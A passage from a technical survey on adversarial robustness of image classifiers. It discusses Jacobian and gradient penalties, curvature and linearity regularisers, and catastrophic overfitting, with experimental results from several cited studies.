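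Another way to study dimension is to keep the network fixed and restrict the attacker. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confines perturbations of ImageNet-sized inputs to a fixed subspace and varies the subspace's dimension and the perturbation's size. Under the local linear model, the attacker can use only the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace. For a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional input space, that part is typically $\sqrt{k/d}$ times as long as the full gradient, so an $\ell_2$ perturbation must be $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as long to have the same effect. With 1% of the dimensions, it must be ten times as long.

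This prediction holds for any gradient, random or not, because the subspace is chosen at random. Attacks in random subspaces therefore test local linearity but can't show whether the Jacobian is random. To test for structure in the Jacobian, one could compute the leading eigenvectors of $G$ from one set of images and restrict attacks on other images to their span. If the gradients were independent random directions, these attacks would work no better than attacks in a random subspace of the same dimension.

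## Training experiments that change the Jacobian or local linearity

Networks with different gradients usually differ in other ways, such as architecture or margin size, so measurements alone can't show whether small gradients make a network robust. Training experiments test this more directly by changing the gradients on purpose. Under the local linear model, halving the length of the margin gradient while keeping the margin the same should double the distance to the decision boundary.

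### The first-order form of adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the worst value of the loss $\ell$ within a ball around each training example. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $\epsilon$, the first-order estimate that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_1 .$$

For $\ell_2$ perturbations, the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient replaces the $\ell_1$ norm. Minimising the right-hand side is ordinary training with a gradient penalty. This requires no search for perturbations, but the optimiser has to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights, which takes an extra backward pass. Drucker and LeCun used this "double backpropagation" in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data.

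A penalty on the Jacobian follows from the same approximation, as Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, show. Suppose the loss changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of $\ell_2$ change in the logits. Then

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon\Lambda\,\|J\|_F \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon\Lambda^2}{2}\,\|J\|_F^2 ,$$

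where $\|J\|_F$ is the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. The last step uses $a \le (1+a^2)/2$. For cross-entropy, $\Lambda$ is at most $\sqrt2$. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of all the Jacobian's entries.

A network can lower the penalty on its loss gradient or its Jacobian without becoming more robust. In a two-class network with margin gradient $g$, the loss gradient is $-(1-p)\,g$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. If the margin is 5, doubling every logit makes the loss gradient about 74 times smaller without moving the decision boundary. Scaling down every logit by the same factor lowers the Jacobian penalty and also leaves the boundary in place, although cross-entropy discourages this because it is lower when margins are larger.

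### Early Jacobian penalties

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, added a penalty on the Frobenius norm in a second phase of training, after the network was already accurate. They justify it with a lower bound on the first-order distance:

$$r(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\min_i m_i(x)}{\sqrt2\,\|J(x)\|_F} .$$

The bound holds because the squared length of the difference between two rows of the Jacobian is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths. It gets looser as the number of classes grows. If the $K$ rows are perpendicular and equally long, the first-order distance is $\sqrt K$ times the bound, or about 32 times for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

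On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the average length of *DeepFool* perturbations from 1.21% to 3.42% of the image's length, and accuracy rose slightly, from 88.79% to 89.16%. On MNIST, the perturbation length rose from 20.7% to 34.2%, but accuracy fell by 0.64 points.

On MNIST, the average Jacobian norm fell by a factor of 4.4, but the adversarial perturbations became only 1.7 times as long, well short of a proportional increase. Smaller margins probably explain part of the shortfall, and changes in the Jacobian away from the image may explain another part. The penalised network's Jacobian norm was 75% larger at the adversarial examples than at the original images, compared with 34% for the undefended network. However, the penalised network's adversarial examples were also further from the original images.

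Jakubovitz and Giryes tested their Jacobian penalty with DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels. These attacks are weak by later standards, and DeepFool can miss short adversarial perturbations, so the distances it measured may be too long. Against JSMA on MNIST, a penalty on the loss gradient worked better.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, made the penalty cheaper and used stronger attacks. Instead of computing the full Jacobian, they estimate its Frobenius norm from a random unit vector $v$ in the $K$-dimensional output space, using

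$$\|J\|_F^2 = K\;\mathbb E\,\|v^\top J\|^2 .$$

A single random vector per image is enough in practice, because the errors average out over a batch.

They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps within a fixed limit, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. On MNIST, the penalty improved robustness to both attacks and reduced the Jacobian norm on test images from 32.9 to 1.1 without lowering accuracy. By varying the strength of the penalty, they found that they could typically double the distance to the nearest adversarial example with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

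The benefit also held under the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, but the PGD results were mixed when the penalty was combined with adversarial training. The Carlini–Wagner attack wasn't tuned carefully, and for some images it failed to fool a ResNet-18 at any distance. These experiments are good evidence that the penalty helps, but they don't establish how robust the networks are.

### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

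Gradient penalties were thought to work much less well than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) challenged this in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, using Swin-B, a smaller version of the Swin-L transformer. They penalised the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient at unperturbed images only. They weighted the loss by 0.8 and the penalty by 1.2, which in the first-order formula corresponds to a perturbation limit of 6/255 rather than the 4/255 used in the main test.

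The comparison network was trained adversarially with three PGD steps, following the recipe that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues call state of the art. Both networks started from the same kind of pretrained model. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at three perturbation limits.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
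| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The gradient penalty reaches about 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in 63% of the computing time. A stronger penalty raises robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowers clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. An adversarially trained Swin-L reaches 59.56%.

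These gains don't appear to come from gradient masking. AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network were also less effective against the penalised network than perturbations made directly for the penalised network, leaving 63.59% accuracy instead of 54%. With gradient masking, one would often expect the transferred perturbations to be more effective.

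The ImageNet results come from a single group, which also found a similar gap on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. The penalised network was more accurate on clean images, at 77.74% against 69.81%.

### Why the penalty needs smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the earlier disappointing results to ReLU. They replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with smooth activations (GELU or SiLU), fine-tuned each version briefly, and then applied the same training recipes to all of them.

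| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU adds about 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only one point with adversarial training. The network with one hidden layer shows why the two might differ. With activation $\sigma$, its gradient is

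$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j .$$

Changing $w_j$ affects this gradient directly and also through the slope $\sigma'(w_j \cdot x)$. The second effect depends on $\sigma''$, which is zero for a ReLU everywhere except at the kink. The derivative of the penalty used in training therefore omits the jumps in the gradient that occur as units switch on or off. The very low clean accuracy with ReLU suggests that the optimisation failed, not that the penalty shrank the gradients without producing robustness.

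Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that even smooth networks fail to train with a strong penalty if the initial learning rate is too high or the optimiser doesn't adapt its step sizes.

Under adversarial training, a smoother activation doesn't always make a network more robust. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply an activation bends at zero and found the best robustness when its maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. The maximum is 0.25 for the ordinary softplus and 0.5 for the ordinary SiLU, so the best activations in these experiments are closer to ReLU than either of those is. They ran each setting only once, and their explanation concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input.

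### The slope away from the input

The accuracy gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training grows quickly with the size of the perturbation, from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. Each doubling of the limit multiplies the gap by roughly three to four, and a second-order error in the loss would grow fourfold. This is what one would expect if the penalty controls the slope of the loss at the image but leaves some curvature uncontrolled. However, accuracy needn't change in proportion to the loss, and adversarial training at a smaller limit might have done better at that limit.

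Measurements along the attack path support the same conclusion. At the original images, the loss gradient has an average $\ell_2$ length of 0.31 in both robust networks. Their average normalised curvature, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction divided by the gradient's length, is also nearly the same, at 2.15 with the penalty and 2.17 with adversarial training. But a short way along a PGD perturbation, the penalised network has clearly higher curvature, and its gradient and loss then grow faster. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted to clean images.

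Even these robust networks aren't guaranteed to be nearly linear throughout the ball. The longest perturbation allowed at 4/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of 6.1. If the normalised curvature stayed at 2.15 and this perturbation lay in the most curved direction, it could change the gradient by 13 times the gradient's original length. In practice, the gradient grows considerably along the attack path in both networks.

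Ordinary training gives a normalised curvature of about $10^4$, so the penalty reduces curvature as well as slope. The experiment therefore shows that a network can be trained to have both small gradients and robustness, but not that the local linear model was accurate for the ordinary network.

Applying the gradient penalty at perturbed images instead of the original ones closes the accuracy gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the adversarially trained network for one epoch with a penalty on the gradient at adversarial examples, and its accuracy at 4/255 rose slightly to 56.49%. This method requires a search for perturbations, which a gradient penalty on the original images avoids.

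### Penalising curvature and nonlinearity

Another approach is to penalise curvature itself. The training method of Qin and colleagues starts from the inequality

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x),$$

where $\gamma$ is their local linearity measure, the largest error of the linear approximation in the ball. The inequality is just the triangle inequality, so it holds even for very nonlinear networks. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises both terms on the right, evaluated at the perturbation where the linear approximation is worst. LLR still needs a search for that perturbation, but fewer steps suffice than in standard adversarial training. On ImageNet, training was five times faster.

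In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and others proposed curvature regularisation (CURE), which requires less computation. It penalises curvature only along the loss gradient, where they had found it to be highest, instead of searching the whole ball.

Qin and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using a WRN-28-8 network with softplus activations for all of them. They also included TRADES, an adversarial training method that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The weak attack takes 20 steps using the sign of the gradient, and the strong one targets each incorrect class separately.

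| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% | 7.97 |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% | 3.13 |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% | 2.15 |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% | 3.11 |

Penalising curvature in one direction recovers most of the robustness of adversarial training, and penalising the largest error of the linear approximation within the perturbation ball gives slightly more robustness than adversarial training. Networks trained with either penalty also lose less accuracy than adversarially trained networks when the attack gets stronger. But networks trained with TRADES, which does not explicitly penalise nonlinearity, lose even less, so linearity penalties are not the only way to get a small drop.

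On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR reached 47% accuracy at 4/255, a record in 2019. Qin and colleagues measured this on only 1,000 images and with an attack other than AutoAttack, so the result isn't directly comparable with the later Swin-B results.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training takes little compute, but it can fail to provide the same benefits because it can make the network's loss nonlinear in a way that defeats only the one-step attack. For example, the loss along the attack's path might rise from 0.1 to 3 halfway to the perturbation limit, then fall back to 0.1 at the limit. The one-step attack jumps straight to the limit, where the loss is low, so training doesn't correct the peak that an attack with smaller steps would find.

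Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting because robustness can collapse suddenly during training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw it when they trained Swin-B with one-step attacks from random starting points. Just before this network collapsed, around epoch 43, it was only 0.8 points less robust than the gradient-penalised one. At epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy against the one-step attack but 9.78% against PGD with 100 steps. The gradient-penalised network didn't collapse over the same 100 epochs.

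Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a remedy in 2020, a penalty on misalignment between the gradient at the input and the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ in the ball:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big) .$$

The penalty is zero if the gradient keeps its direction, whatever its magnitude, so it doesn't make the network robust by itself. It keeps the one-step attack effective so that adversarial training can make the network robust.

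In 2023, Rocamora and others proposed a linearity penalty that uses only values of the loss. It takes two random points in the ball, $x+\eta_1$ and $x+\eta_2$, and a random weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and penalises the square of

$$\alpha\,\ell(x+\eta_1) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x+\eta_2) - \ell\big(x + \alpha\eta_1 + (1-\alpha)\eta_2\big) .$$

For a linear loss this is zero. For a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$ (the matrix of second derivatives), it equals

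$$\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(\eta_1-\eta_2)^\top H\,(\eta_1-\eta_2) ,$$

so it measures curvature along random directions. A loss that curved only along its own gradient would look almost linear, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the squared error as a measurement on Swin-B, its average was about 190 times smaller with the gradient penalty than after ordinary training, and about 430 times smaller with adversarial training.

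### A penalty without input gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, replace the search for perturbations with directions computed from the forward pass. Their method rewrites each ReLU layer. If $z$ is the vector of weighted sums entering the layer, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12\big(z + |z|\big) = (I - vv^\top)\,z ,$$

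where $v$ is the unit vector along $z - |z|$. The second equality holds because a single reflection, of the kind known as a Householder reflection, turns $z$ into $|z|$. Multiplying out all the layers gives a map with no ReLUs at all plus a correction that depends on the input and has rank at most $L-1$ for a network with $L$ weight matrices.

For each layer, Johnson and Rim take the difference between the ReLU's output and its input, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z$, and pass it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. They add a random multiple of the result to the logits and penalise the network if this changes its prediction. Training with this penalty does not require differentiating the network with respect to its input.

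The method also gives seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space of an MNIST network. Removing these directions from AutoAttack's perturbations reduced the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%. The seven directions given by the method therefore account for much of the perturbations' adversarial effect.

The next table shows the accuracy of the trained networks under AutoAttack, with the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length as a share of the image's length.

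| Relative length | Undefended | Householder penalty | Three-step training | 40-step training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.025 | 98.28% | 98.83% | 98.86% | 98.89% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The penalty matches 40-step adversarial training up to a relative length of 0.012 and three-step training up to 0.020, but does worse than each at larger values. An epoch with the penalty takes 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 for 40-step training. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, both kinds of adversarial training do better than the penalty at every size tested.

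The range where the methods match isn't very informative, because there is little to defend against. Even the undefended network has 98.63% accuracy at 0.020, and the defended networks differ by at most 14 of the 10,000 test images. Johnson and Rim also chose their network from 25 random starts, and they say the small differences need replication across seeds.

The paper describes the decline at larger perturbation sizes as consistent with the locality of the expansion, but the decline doesn't directly measure where the local linear model stops working. The expansion reproduces the output at $x$, but holding $v$ fixed generally gives the wrong slopes. For example, if two units have weighted sums of $(-1,-1)$, both are off. Changing the sums to $(-0.9,-1.1)$ leaves both off, so the layer's output stays at $(0,0)$, but the fixed reflection gives $(0.1,-0.1)$ because it removes only one direction,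 while the true Jacobian removes both units. The decline could therefore come from this error or from a penalty that was too weak for larger perturbations.

### Generalisation bounds

A penalty can control the Jacobian only at training images, so it also matters whether the effect extends to new ones. Wu and Li prove a bound for the penalised loss, which is the ordinary loss plus the Jacobian penalty. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected value on new data is at most

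$$\text{training average} + 2\,\mathcal R + 3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $C$ the largest possible value of the penalised loss. The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R$ measures how well the allowed networks' losses can match random signs on the training set. With 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 1.7% of $C$. Most of the work lies in bounding $\mathcal R$, which Wu and Li do for both the ordinary loss and the Jacobian norm.

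The bound assumes a set of allowed networks, which Wu and Li define by limiting the average Jacobian norm on the training data. Standard theory requires choosing this set before seeing the data. Wu and Li argue that the set can be treated as fixed for the given data, but this isn't valid in general, because the proof relies on the data being random once the set is fixed.

A bigger limitation for robustness is that the penalised loss only approximates the loss under attack. If a network had a tiny Jacobian at every image but its output changed sharply a short distance away, its penalised loss could generalise perfectly and the network would still be vulnerable to attack. Wu and Li's evidence that the approximation is good enough comes from MNIST, where reducing the Jacobian's norms improved accuracy on new data both with and without attacks.

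### Penalised gradients are not random

The success of gradient penalties supports the idea that slopes affect robustness, but it doesn't support the random-Jacobian assumption. The first-order distance depends on the margin and the gradient's length, whatever the gradient's direction. In fact, a successful penalty should make the gradient less random. Take two examples a distance $L$ apart, with margins $m$ and $-m$. The gradient's component along the line between them must average $2m/L$. If the gradient has a constant length $G$ on this line, its average cosine with the line is

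$$\frac{2m}{LG} .$$

Halving $G$ while keeping the margins the same therefore doubles the cosine. The penalty has to remove the components of the gradient that don't help separate the classes, unless the network becomes steeper between the examples.

The gradient penalty and adversarial training both change where Swin-B's loss gradient is large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation, across pixels, between the logarithm of the gradient's size and the logarithm of the image's edge strength. This correlation would be close to zero if the gradient were independent of the image. It was −0.44 after ordinary training and +0.57 with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training. The ordinary network's gradient was therefore also related to the image, but it tended to be larger in flat regions than at edges.

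They also trained a network to align its logit gradients with a map of the image's edges, without penalising the gradients' length. It reached 76.80% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They interpret this as evidence that image-like gradients cause robustness. However, training failed when they aligned the loss gradient with the edges instead, and aligning only the absolute size of the logit gradients gave no robustness, because the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel.

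The successful version may have worked because it made the rows of the Jacobian dependent on each other. It pulls the gradients of all the likely classes towards the same edge map. If two rows point in the same direction, the length of the margin gradient is the difference between their lengths, so it can be short even when both rows are long. This cancellation wouldn't occur if the rows were perpendicular, as they would be in high dimensions under the random-Jacobian assumption.
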